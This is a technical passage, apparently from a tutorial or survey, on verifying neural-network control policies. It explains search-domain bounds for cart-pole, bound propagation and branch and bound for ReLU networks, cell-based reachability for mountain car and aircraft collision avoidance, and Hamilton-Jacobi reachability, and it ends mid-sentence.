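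If the verifier finds an exit from the box, it can count the exit as a failure or as "unknown". Counting it as a failure is sound, because a "safe" verdict then means that the loop never fails and never exceeds the assumed speeds. But an exit alone doesn't show that the pole falls, so the verdict on the original claim is "unknown". Repeating the calculation with a larger box may settle it.

What the verifier must not do is drop the states outside the box and carry on. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, scaled the inputs of a cart-pole network using ranges of ±1.5 m/s for the cart and ±115 degrees per second, or about 2.0 rad/s, for the pole. Suppose someone took these ranges as the search domain for a policy that always pushes right. This policy is hopeless. From an upright start at rest, the equations give:

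| Step | Lean to the left | Speed of the pole |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4° | 1.48 rad/s |
| 6 | 5.1° | 1.79 rad/s |
| 7 | 7.1° | 2.11 rad/s |
| 8 | 9.5° | 2.44 rad/s |
| 9 | 12.3° | past the limit, episode over |

At step 7, the pole is turning faster than 2.0 rad/s, so the state is outside the box. A program that discards states outside the box has nothing left to follow from this starting state. By step 8, it has also discarded the trajectories from every other starting state. From then on, the computed set is empty and cannot intersect the unsafe set, so the program reports that the policy is safe for all 500 steps.

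Anderson avoided this mistake by using the ranges only to bring the inputs to a similar scale, and noted that the scaled velocities can go outside the range from 0 to 1.

The verifier can remove states that exceed a derived limit. For example, an over-approximation may contain a cart moving at 10.4 m/s while still on the track. The derivation proves that no running episode contains such a state, so the verifier can remove it and get a tighter set. An assumed box comes with no such proof, so any state outside it could be reachable.

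### Ranges in published work

The published numbers for cart-pole vary widely, mostly because they serve different purposes.

| Source | Cart velocity | Pole angular velocity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farama Foundation | ±3.4 × 10^38, or infinite | the same | declares the format of observations |
| Anderson | ±1.5 m/s | ±2.0 rad/s | scales the network's inputs |
| *Q-learning with Look-up Table and Recurrent Neural Networks as a Controller* | thresholds at ±0.5 m/s, open beyond | thresholds at ±0.87 rad/s, open beyond | selects an entry in a table of actions |
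| Schenke and Wallscheid | ±7 in normalised units | ±10 rad/s | ends the training episode |
| Derivation above | ±10 m/s | ±4.1 rad/s | contains every state of a running episode |

Schenke and Wallscheid needed finite ranges because their training method searches the state space for regions the policy has rarely visited and starts new episodes there. In their environment, leaving these ranges ends the episode with a reward of −1. An exit is a failure by definition, so a proof would also have to show that the speeds stay within their limits.

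Their ±7 can't be compared directly with 10 m/s, because they scale the track to run from −1 to 1. The pole's ±10 isn't comparable with 4.1 either, because their pole may swing through a full circle and has much more room to gain speed. They also require a cart moving right to start at less than √(7.5(1 − p)), where p is its position. This limit has the same form as v² = 2ad, here applied to braking over the remaining distance 1 − p, and it excludes starts from which the cart could not avoid running off the end.

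### Leaving a variable out

A set can still be useful if it leaves a variable unbounded. Bacci and colleagues describe sets of states by flat faces in directions the user chooses. If no face limits a variable, the set extends forever in that direction. This is always sound, because the larger set contains every state a limited one would.

The cruise control example, in which one car follows another, shows why a finite search domain is useful, since both cars' positions grow without limit. Axis-aligned boxes did not preserve the distance between the cars, so the computed sets included a crash. Octagons preserved the distance but also tracked the cars' positions, so the calculation kept producing new sets and never finished. A custom choice of directions tracked the distance without the positions, which allowed the calculation to finish.

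Bacci and colleagues approximate nonlinear equations by dividing the range of each variable in them into intervals, so those variables must stay bounded. In cart-pole, these are the pole's angle and angular velocity, which appear in sines, cosines and a square. The cart's position and velocity appear only in simple sums, so they can be left out of the bounds.

The policy may also need the variable. A cart-pole network usually receives the cart's position, and without limits on that position, the values of its neurons are unbounded too. In the cruise control example, the network receives the distance and its own car's speed but not its position on the road, so its inputs stay bounded. The claim to be proved may also mention the variable. A set with no limit on the cart's position includes a cart at 3 metres, so it cannot be used to prove that the cart stays within 2.4 metres.

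*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses flat-sided sets, but they must bound every variable because its procedure for refining them requires bounded sets.

A verifier has to account for variables even when they are hidden from the policy. In the cart-pole problem of *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), the policy receives only the position, within ±4.8, and the angle, within ±24 degrees, so its inputs are bounded. The velocities are hidden from the policy, but they still determine the next position and angle.

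### Adding a clip

A user could also edit the environment to clip the velocities. This makes the state space finite by construction, as in Mountain Car, but the proof then applies only to the edited system.

Suppose the clip limits the cart to 1.5 m/s. Under the strongest possible braking, the cart needs about 13 centimetres to stop from that speed and nearly half a metre to stop from 3 m/s. A policy that starts braking only 30 centimetres before the end of the track might pass verification with the clip but let an unclipped cart run off the end.

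Clipping the speeds at ±10 m/s and ±4.1 rad/s would be harmless for the default initial set, because no running episode reaches those limits. The derivation that shows this also makes the clip unnecessary. A tighter clip is legitimate if the real machine has the same limit, for example because its motor controller cuts the power above a certain speed. The model then has to reproduce the controller's actual behavior.

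Walker2D clips its observations, which does not change the physics. If the finished controller clips its sensor readings the same way, the clip is part of the policy and a proof can include it. The network's inputs then have a finite range, but the true velocities still need a finite search domain.

### What a failed search for counterexamples shows

With a finite box, we can draw states uniformly at random, run the policy from each and look for failures, though this can miss some. We can't do this with an infinite range because it has no uniform distribution.

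In the derived cart-pole box, such a search should find many failures for any policy. The stopping-distance formula v² = 2ad implies that in about a third of the box, the cart is already moving too fast to stop before the end of the track. These are the irrecoverable states that Tan and colleagues describe. Finding no failures there would point to a bug in the search. The failures it finds aren't counterexamples to the claim about cart-pole unless the policy can reach those states from the initial set.

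Sampling from the initial set avoids that confusion, but the result is statistical. If 10,000 random starts produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of the initial set, by volume, leads to failure. Kazemi and Soudjani ran 50,000 trajectories of a cart-pole policy that had to keep the cart within one metre of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees, and the policy failed in 515 of them. From this they calculated that the true probability of success is at least 0.975, with a confidence of 1 − 4 × 10^−10. The calculation required no box, but it doesn't identify any set of states from which the policy always succeeds.

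A search that finds no failure is a proof if it covers every state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) expresses the existence of a failure as a formula: some starting state with all four variables within ±0.05 leads to too large a lean within ten steps. If the formula has no solution, the controller is correct for those starting states over those ten steps. Ten steps last only a fifth of a second, but a policy that always pushes right drops the pole at step 9, so the result is not trivial. The proof also replaces the physics with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright, so it could miss a failure that depends on the difference between the two.

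## Finding every action the policy can take in a region

A verifier finds every action the policy can output in a region of states by calculating bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every state in the region.

A very small policy is enough to show the method. Its only inputs are the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, both positive to the right, and it has two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2θ + ω)

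h2 = ReLU(−2θ − ω)

The policy pushes right when h1 ≥ h2 and left otherwise. Real cart-pole networks are larger. Bacci and Parker use three layers of 64 neurons, also made up of weighted sums and ReLUs.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method carries a range for each variable through the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The highest value comes from the opposite ends. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero.

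Let box A be the states with θ between 0.05 and 0.10 and ω between −0.05 and 0.05. In this box, 2θ + ω is at least 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05 and at most 2 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25. So h1 lies between 0.05 and 0.25, and h2 is zero because its input is always negative. The policy therefore pushes right everywhere in box A.

Box B is larger, with θ between 0 and 0.10 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1. 2θ + ω runs from −0.1 to 0.3, which puts h1 between 0 and 0.3 and h2 between 0 and 0.1. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which action the policy takes. In this case the policy does take both actions, pushing left at θ = 0, ω = −0.1 and right at θ = 0.10, ω = 0.

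Ranges can also overlap only because the bounds are loose, since interval propagation does not account for how neurons vary together. In box B, h1 and h2 are never both positive, but their ranges include h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0.1, which interval propagation treats as possible at the same time. Suppose a larger network passed 0.35 − h1 − h2 to another ReLU. Interval propagation would give this input a range of −0.05 to 0.35, although its true minimum is 0.05. Such errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

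### Straight-line bounds for a ReLU

As before, z is the input of a ReLU, y its output, and l and u the bounds on z. If l ≥ 0, then y = z, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0. Only when l is negative and u is positive does the ReLU have a kink inside the range. Bacci and Parker then add two lower limits to the upper line given earlier:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph, these enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the true function. Writing q for 2θ + ω, the upper constraints in box B are

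h1 ≤ 0.75q + 0.075

h2 ≤ −0.25q + 0.075

Adding the two constraints gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5q + 0.15. Since q is at most 0.3, the sum is at most 0.3, compared with 0.4 from intervals. The input to the extra neuron is therefore at least 0.05, so its ReLU is always active. The bound improves because both constraints still contain q, so as q changes, a rise in one upper bound partly cancels a fall in the other.

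*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, applies the same idea to a whole network. It starts at the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU with straight lines, until it has a bound that depends only on the network's inputs. This bound is linear, so its minimum over a box is easy to find. For the lower side of the triangle, the program uses a single line, y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1 that it can adjust to tighten the final bound. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

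### An exact encoding

A mixed-integer program describes a ReLU exactly. It adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as the greatest possible size of z:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ z + M(1 − d)

y ≤ Md

These constraints force y = z if d = 1 and y = 0 if d = 0. A solver can then search a box for the state that minimizes h1 − h2. In box B it would find a minimum of −0.1 at θ = 0 and ω = −0.1, a concrete state from which the policy pushes left.

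M = 0.2 would be too small, because the encoding would exclude every state in box B where 2θ + ω exceeds 0.2, and a proof could miss a failure there. A very large M is valid but slow, because solvers usually begin by letting d take fractional values, and with M = 10 this allows y to be as high as 5 when z = 0. Replacing M with u or −l in the appropriate constraints lowers that maximum to 0.075 for h1, and the encoding with fractional d is then exactly the triangle above.

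*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses this kind of encoding, with bounds from interval propagation, to find the maximum outputs of 18 networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs. The results matched the theoretical values to within 10^−14.

### From scores to actions

When a policy chooses the action with the highest score, comparing separate ranges for the scores can fail to rule out actions the policy never takes. If the scores estimate future reward, for example, they may all rise and fall together across a box. "Right" could range from 80 to 95 and "left" from 78 to 93, so the ranges overlap even if "right" is always two points ahead. It is better to bound the difference between the two scores, which can rule out "left".

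Bacci and Parker do this by adding an "action layer" to the network for each action a. Its output is negative where the policy chooses a and positive where it chooses something else. Bounds on this output give three possible answers for a box:

- If the upper bound is below zero, the policy always chooses a.
- If the lower bound is above zero, the policy never chooses a.
- If zero lies between the bounds, the answer is undecided.

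If the policy can only move left or right, proving that it never moves right in a region also proves that it always moves left there. With three or more actions, ruling out one leaves more than one possibility, so the verifier repeats the search for each action.

When a policy outputs a continuous action, such as a torque, the bounds on its output over the box give a range that contains every torque it can apply there, so the verifier does not need to compare scores. For a policy that chooses actions at random, the verifier bounds the probability of each action instead.

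### Splitting undecided boxes

Branch and bound divides an undecided box in two and calculates new bounds for each half. Smaller boxes usually have tighter bounds, and fewer of their ReLUs have a kink inside the range. Box B needs only two splits to isolate the states where the action changes:

| θ | ω | Range of h1 − h2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | undecided (box B) |
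| 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | right |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | −0.1 to 0 | 0 to 0.2 | right |
| 0 to 0.05 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | undecided |

A difference of exactly zero counts as "right" because this policy pushes right when the scores are equal. Three quarters of box B is now decided. In the remaining quarter, the policy switches action along the line ω = −2θ, which runs between opposite corners of the box.

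Further splits can never remove that line. Cutting the remaining box into four settles two quarters, one on each side of the line, and leaves two undecided. (The quarter on the left-push side touches the line at one corner, where the policy pushes right. The verifier can still mark this quarter "left" because the neighbouring "right" box contains the same corner.) Each round of cuts halves the undecided area but doubles the number of undecided boxes. After five rounds, 32 boxes remain, covering 1/128 of box B.

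Bacci and Parker therefore stop splitting at a chosen precision. In any box that is still undecided, the verifier can allow both pushes. This is safe because the policy's actual push is always one of them, but it adds trajectories the policy would never produce. With all four cart-pole variables, the boundary between left and right is a three-dimensional surface, so halving the width of every box multiplies the number of boxes along it by about eight.

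The choice of which variable to split also affects how much computation the search takes. Bacci and Parker halve the longest side, so their choice depends on the units. In the full search domain for cart-pole derived earlier, the cart's velocity spans 20 m/s and the pole's angle only 0.42 radians. If no box were decided early, the search would go through 15 rounds of splits, producing 32,768 boxes, before it divided the angle. Li and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then splits the variable with the largest product. They often prefer it in practice, though it doesn't always do better.

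A verifier can also split on the state of a neuron. For box B, one case would assume that the input of h1 is at least zero and the other that it is at most zero. This cuts the box along the line ω = −2θ, and no further splits are needed, but the pieces are no longer boxes. For a network with only a few inputs, splitting the inputs is often practical, and it produces boxes that the next stage of the calculation can use directly.

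### Testing a rule about outputs

The same bounds can test a rule such as "never push left in this box". Let Y be the set of forbidden outputs, here those with h1 < h2, and let R be an over-approximation of all outputs the network can produce from the box.

- If R and Y have no output in common, the policy obeys the rule throughout the box.
- If R lies entirely inside Y, every state in the box violates the rule.
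- If R lies partly inside Y, the result is unknown.

In box A, h1 − h2 lies between 0.05 and 0.25, so the policy obeys the rule. In the mirror image of box A, with θ between −0.10 and −0.05, the difference lies between −0.25 and −0.05, so every state violates the rule. For box B, the bounds alone give "unknown", but running the network at θ = 0, ω = −0.1 shows a violation. This is why Li and colleagues usually search for a counterexample first, then compute bounds in a single pass, and use branch and bound only if neither step settles the question.

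### The worst case

The network Bacci and Parker use has 192 ReLUs, each of which can be on or off, so there are 2^192 (about 6 × 10^57) combinations. Most of them can't occur with only four inputs, but the number that can may still be enormous.

The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification remains hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, adding small random noise to every weight does not make exact verification efficient for all networks, so the hardness does not depend only on unlikely coincidences among the weights. The result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

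Control policies often have an advantage here because they have few inputs. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), the number of regions within which a ReLU network is linear grows at most in proportion to n^(kd), where n is the number of neurons in each of k hidden layers and d is the number of inputs. With four inputs and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, n^(kd) is 64^4, or about 17 million, which a computer could work through. With three such layers, it is 64^12, or about 5 × 10^21. The paper also proves that, under another standard assumption, no method can do substantially better in the worst case than listing the regions. Branch and bound is still useful because it can often settle a large box without examining every region in it.

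### What current verifiers can handle

The yearly VNN-COMP competition runs network verifiers on shared problems with time limits. Its 2026 results, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include several sets from control:

| Problem set | What the network does | Problems | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
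| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, from 5 inputs | 186 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all |
| cersyve | combines a policy, its dynamics and a safety certificate, with 2 to 6 state variables | 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all |
| LSNC-ReLU | combines a quadrotor controller, its dynamics and a stability certificate, with 6 inputs | 80 | α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all; the next best solved 9 |
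| Adaptive cruise control | belongs to a nonlinear car-following problem | 50 | α,β-CROWN solved all; Vibecheck and PyRAT solved 49 |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft, from 4 inputs | 60 | nine tools solved all |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, more than the cart-pole policy above. When researchers first verified them, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 limit was 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Size alone does not determine difficulty, since most tools failed on the LSNC-ReLU network, which has just 275 parameters.

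α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include its developers' report that a new way of discarding parts of boxes cut running time by more than half on one set of stability problems. The program also handles sines, cosines, products and quotients, so it can bound the cart-pole equations along with the policy. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a program that its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

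Marabou instead combines logical search with linear programming. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a new implementation of Reluplex, an earlier procedure for verifying ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues list it as able to give exact answers for fully connected and convolutional networks. It was not in the competition in 2025 or 2026, so it has no figures from those years to compare with the table.

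Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can cause errors because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision. For a state very close to the line ω = −2θ, rounding could change the push, so a carefully designed verifier treats differences smaller than the possible rounding error as undecided.

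Each competition problem is also a single question about a network, but verifying a closed loop can require finding the policy's actions in a very large number of boxes. At two seconds per box, a million boxes would take 23 days to process one at a time. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, which makes calculations this large more practical.

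## Searching a bounded state space cell by cell

A verifier can follow the closed loop from one part of a finite search domain to the next if it has a way to find the policy's actions in any part. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 method does this with small boxes, or cells. It handles the network and the physics separately, so it works with any network verifier.

### The algorithm

1. Divide the search domain into cells.
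2. For each cell, list every action the policy can take somewhere in it.
3. Mark the cells that contain initial states.
4. For each marked cell and each action on its list, bound the states that the physics can produce one step later.
5. Mark every cell that these bounds touch. These are the marked cells for the next step.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 up to the horizon.

If no cell marked at a given step contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe at that step. The lists of actions need to be computed only once, because neither the cells nor the policy changes.

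In one cell of Mountain Car's state space, the position lies between −0.50 and −0.49, the velocity lies between 0.010 and 0.011, and the policy pushes right. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the next position lies between −0.490 and −0.479 and the next velocity between about 0.0112 and 0.0123. On a uniform grid of such cells, these possible next states cover about the area of one cell but overlap four, and the next step of the analysis starts from all four in full.

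The search rounds up to whole cells at every step, so the computed set usually spreads faster than the real one. Cells with two possible actions make the computed set spread further. Julian and Kochenderfer recover a little precision by also bounding the difference between the next velocity and the next position. The current velocity cancels out of this difference, and the extra bounds cut two corners off the box of next states.

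### The mountain-car study

Writing p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the study uses these equations:

next p = p + v

next v = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p)

The push u is −1 (left), 0 or 1 (right), and δ is a disturbance no larger than w in either direction. The position and velocity ranges are the same as in Gymnasium's version, and the goal is to reach the right-hand end, p = 0.6.

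Julian and Kochenderfer first solved the task by value iteration rather than trial and error, using the known equations to calculate the best action at each point of a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities. They then trained a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons to reproduce the scores in the resulting table, and the network chose the same action as the table 97.8% of the time. The verification uses only the network's weights, so it would work the same way on a network trained by reinforcement learning. However, such a network might switch between actions in more places, which would leave more cells with two possible actions.

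The final division has 341,523 cells of different sizes. Julian and Kochenderfer listed the possible actions in three ways, each on a single processor:

| Method | Actions found, over all cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random states per cell | 344,126 | 173 s |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 s |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 s (about 16 hours) |

ReluVal, which propagates bounds through the network and splits boxes where necessary, found every action. Sampling missed one, and the result is no longer a proof if an action is missing, because that action's successors may go unmarked. Reluplex listed three extra actions that the policy takes only just outside the cells, because its numerical tolerance let it search slightly past their edges. These extra actions do not invalidate the proof. The total number of actions also shows that fewer than 1% of the cells have more than one possible action.

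To prove that the car reaches the goal, Julian and Kochenderfer marked every cell at the start. With no disturbance, the marked set shrank until it contained only states at p = 0.6, so the car gets there from every position and velocity in the range. Following the sets took a couple of seconds.

The printed equations don't stop the car at the ends of the range. The program presumably does, since a car arriving at 0.6 would otherwise leave the grid. This matters because a program that stopped tracking cars that left the grid on the left could also end up with only goal states marked.

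The model resembles both of Gymnasium's versions but matches neither:

| | 2019 model | Mountain Car | Mountain Car Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | left, none or right | left, none or right | any strength up to the maximum |
| Largest change in velocity from one push | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| Velocity used to update the position | old | new | new |
| Goal position | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
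| Starting states | the whole range | −0.6 to −0.4, at rest | −0.6 to −0.4, at rest |

The larger starting set and the more distant goal make the 2019 claim stronger than the same claim about Gymnasium's task. The more distant goal adds little difficulty, though, because the top of the hill is at about 0.52 and a car that gets over it rolls the rest of the way to 0.6. The 2019 model's stronger push also makes the task easier than Gymnasium's discrete version. A car at rest on the right-hand slope can climb from positions beyond about 0.31 in the 2019 model, but only from beyond about 0.39 in the discrete version. The proof therefore doesn't apply to Gymnasium's equations, and the same network would need a new one.

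### Why a cell must not reach itself

Suppose the car is nearly at rest on the right-hand slope, in a cell with positions from 0.40 to 0.41 and velocities from 0 to 0.001. The policy pushes right, which adds 0.0015 to the velocity, and gravity subtracts about 0.0009, so the velocity rises by roughly 0.0006 per step. A car that starts at rest is therefore still in the cell after one step but has left it after two.

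The algorithm can't establish this because it records that the cell is marked but not where in the cell the car is. At each later step it allows for a car at rest, which stays in the cell, so the cell remains marked forever. The calculation therefore shows a car stuck on the hillside, so the proof that every car reaches the goal fails.

Cutting the cell in half at a velocity of 0.0005 solves the problem. A car in the lower half gains more than 0.0005 in one step, so it must move to a higher-velocity cell. Julian and Kochenderfer repeatedly divided cells that could reach themselves. Most of the small cells were at low speeds, where the position barely changes, around p = −0.45 near the bottom of the valley, and around p = 0.4, where the push only just overcomes gravity.

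A loop of two or more cells outside the goal also blocks the proof that the policy reaches the goal. When the policy only has to avoid unsafe states, loops are harmless as long as every cell in them is safe. A balanced pole, for example, can stay in the same cell indefinitely.

Disturbances make progress harder to prove. With w = 0.25, the disturbance can cancel a quarter of the push, and the gain at p = 0.40 falls from 0.0006 to about 0.0002 per step, so a cell there would have to be about a third as tall. The proof holds up to w = 0.25. Julian and Kochenderfer also simulated 10,000 random starts with a disturbance that always opposed the push, and every car reached the goal for w below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, there is neither a proof nor a known failure. Smaller cells might extend the proof into part of that range, but the simulations may also have missed failures, because always opposing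 the push is not necessarily the most harmful disturbance.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The second study concerns VerticalCAS, a simplified system inspired by ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine advisories every second, such as "do not climb" or "descend at least 1,500 feet per minute". The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies level. The system must prevent a near midair collision, in which the two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

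The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, a countdown of up to 40 seconds to the loss of horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Nine networks, one for each previous advisory, reproduce scores from value iteration, as the mountain-car network does.

The analysis divides altitude into 230 intervals, narrower near zero, and climb rate into 43. Together with 41 countdown values and nine previous advisories, this gives 3.65 million cells. Checking nine possible advisories in each cell took 32.8 million queries to Reluplex and 175 CPU-hours. The reachability calculation started from every cell with 40 seconds left and no earlier alert. When the countdown reached zero, no reachable cell was within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude, so the system is safe if the pilot responds as assumed.

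One assumption is that a pilot who has to change climb rate accelerates at between g/4 and g/3, depending on the advisory, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2, the marked cells include near collisions and the proof fails.

The proof also fails when the pilot's response can be delayed by up to three seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer model this delay by letting the pilot follow any advisory from the previous three seconds. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, and the system now advises a climb. The pilot then starts to follow the earlier advisory to descend, and the cycle can repeat until the aircraft come too close. Forbidding more than one reversal of direction restores the proof. For this analysis, they had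 to store the number of reversals and the recent advisories along with each cell.

Later in 2019, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer used ReluVal to analyse a new set of VerticalCAS networks. ReluVal answered 52.5 million queries in 5.54 CPU-hours, about 50 times as fast per query as Reluplex had been. They also measured how the safety margin shrinks as the pilot's acceleration becomes less predictable. With exact accelerations, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when the countdown ended. An error of 5 feet per second squared in either direction reduced this minimum to 101 feet, and with an error of 6 the proof failed.

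The same paper covers HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Analyzing it required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours, even with both aircraft's speeds fixed. At every step, the program marked the cells at the edge of sensor range again, because another aircraft could appear there at any time. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, listing the actions took about a hundred times as long. Many cells then permitted both a strong left and a strong right turn, and the proof failed.

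The near collisions in these failed proofs may be spurious. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a search that finds real ones. It rounds the positions, speeds and heading before the network receives them, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs, and runs the network on each input it needs. The search starts from the collision states and works backward to find which encounters lead to them.

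They proved a similar system with larger networks safe at the same fixed speeds as HorizontalCAS. The proof took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or about two CPU-hours at most. It covers only a controller that rounds its inputs, whereas the cell method covers the original network. With the full range of speeds, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collision also occurred without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

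### How the number of cells grows

With 100 intervals for each of n variables, a grid has 100^n cells. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give a more recent figure for the cost of bounding a policy on such a grid. They used α,β-CROWN on 100 million grid points, which took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, or 18 microseconds per point. ReluVal needed about 214 microseconds per cell for the mountain car in 2019, on one ordinary processor and with a different network. At the 2025 rate:

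| State variables | Cells | Memory at one bit per cell | Time to bound the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.25 kB | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 12.5 MB | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 125 GB | 208 days |

Halving the cell width along every axis multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions, 16 in four and 64 in six. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divided the initial states of ACAS Xu into uniform cells and did not reach a complete proof. It proposes splitting only the variable that most influences the system.

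A hundred intervals per axis may also be too coarse. On the cart-pole domain derived earlier, they would be 0.048 metres wide for the cart's position and 0.2 m/s wide for its velocity. One push changes the velocity by slightly less than 0.2 m/s. So if a cell covers rightward velocities between 0 and 0.2 m/s, some cart at the cell's right edge crosses into the next position interval and stays in the same velocity interval, whichever way the policy pushes.

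The calculation can therefore move the cart one interval to the right at every step. Starting from the centre, it marks a cell beyond the end of the track after 50 steps, or one second, unless it has already marked a cell where the pole has fallen. This happens however good the policy is. Narrower velocity intervals would prevent this particular sequence but add more cells. The mountain-car proof used about 340,000 cells, and a comparable resolution in four dimensions would need more than 100 billion.

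### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also uses a grid, but it stores a number at each point instead of a mark and works backward from the failure states. It starts with a margin l(s), which is positive for safe states and zero or negative for unsafe ones. For the cart's position alone, the margin could be 2.4 − |x|.

The value V(s, t) is the smallest margin on the way from state s at time t to the horizon T. A cart at 2.0 metres has a margin of 0.4, but if it will roll to 2.3 metres before turning back, its value is 0.1. For a fixed policy without disturbances, the calculation in discrete steps is

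V(s, T) = l(s)

V(s, t) = the smaller of l(s) and V(f(s, π(s)), t+1)

The states with a value of zero or less form the backward reachable tube, which contains every state that leads to failure within the horizon. The policy is safe if no initial state lies in the tube. With disturbances, V is the smallest margin that any disturbance can cause.

In continuous time, the corresponding equation is

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(s) − V } = 0, where H = the minimum over d of ∇V · f(s, π(s), d)

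Here f is the rate at which the state changes, d is the disturbance, and ∇V is the slope of V in each state variable. Either the first term is zero, so V stays constant along the worst-case run, or V equals l(s), so the margin is already at its smallest.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the more common use of the method, in which the controller is not fixed. The calculation then also maximises over the available controls, as in a game against the disturbance. The resulting tube contains the irrecoverable states. From any state outside it, some controller can avoid failure, but a particular trained policy may not, so verifying a policy requires the version above, with π in the equation.

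The standard theory also assumes that the rate of change varies continuously with the state. A cart-pole policy that jumps from a full push left to a full push right breaks this assumption, so the discrete calculation suits it better.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the usual limit for grid solvers at five or six state variables, with running times of seconds to minutes. Smaller problems can now be solved much faster. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. With 51 points per axis, the same problem took 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that has to update its calculation 30 times a second.

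These solvers estimate slopes from neighbouring points and interpolate between them, so they can err in either direction, while the cell method always errs toward marking too much. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) notes that even high-order schemes become inaccurate where the value function V has a kink. Kinks are common because V is a minimum.

A grid calculation of this kind is sound if each cell stores the lowest margin found in it or in any cell its successors touch, because the stored number is then never higher than the true value. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) develops lower and upper bounds that account for the error of the grid. *CARe* instead proves an error bound for a value function learned by a neural network.

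### The edge of the grid

To estimate a slope at the edge, the solver needs values from outside the grid. For an angle that covers a full circle, it can take them from the opposite edge. Otherwise it has to extrapolate. Weekly and Bayen's solver continues the values in a straight line. They compare it with hj_reachability, which by default extrapolates away from zero, so positive values become more positive outside the grid. In effect, hj_reachability treats a run as safe if it leaves the grid from a point with a positive value.

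In their four-dimensional problem, where the computed tube touches the edge of the grid, switching hj_reachability to straight-line extrapolation shrank its tube by 5.6%. Bansal and colleagues advise making the grid large enough to enclose both the target set and the reachable set or tube. For cart-pole, the grid should therefore extend past both termination limits and cover at least the velocity ranges derived earlier.

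### Policies that act on wrong readings

Lin and colleagues apply the method to controllers that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state. If e is the error, the policy acts on s + e while the physics acts on s. They treat e as another disturbance:

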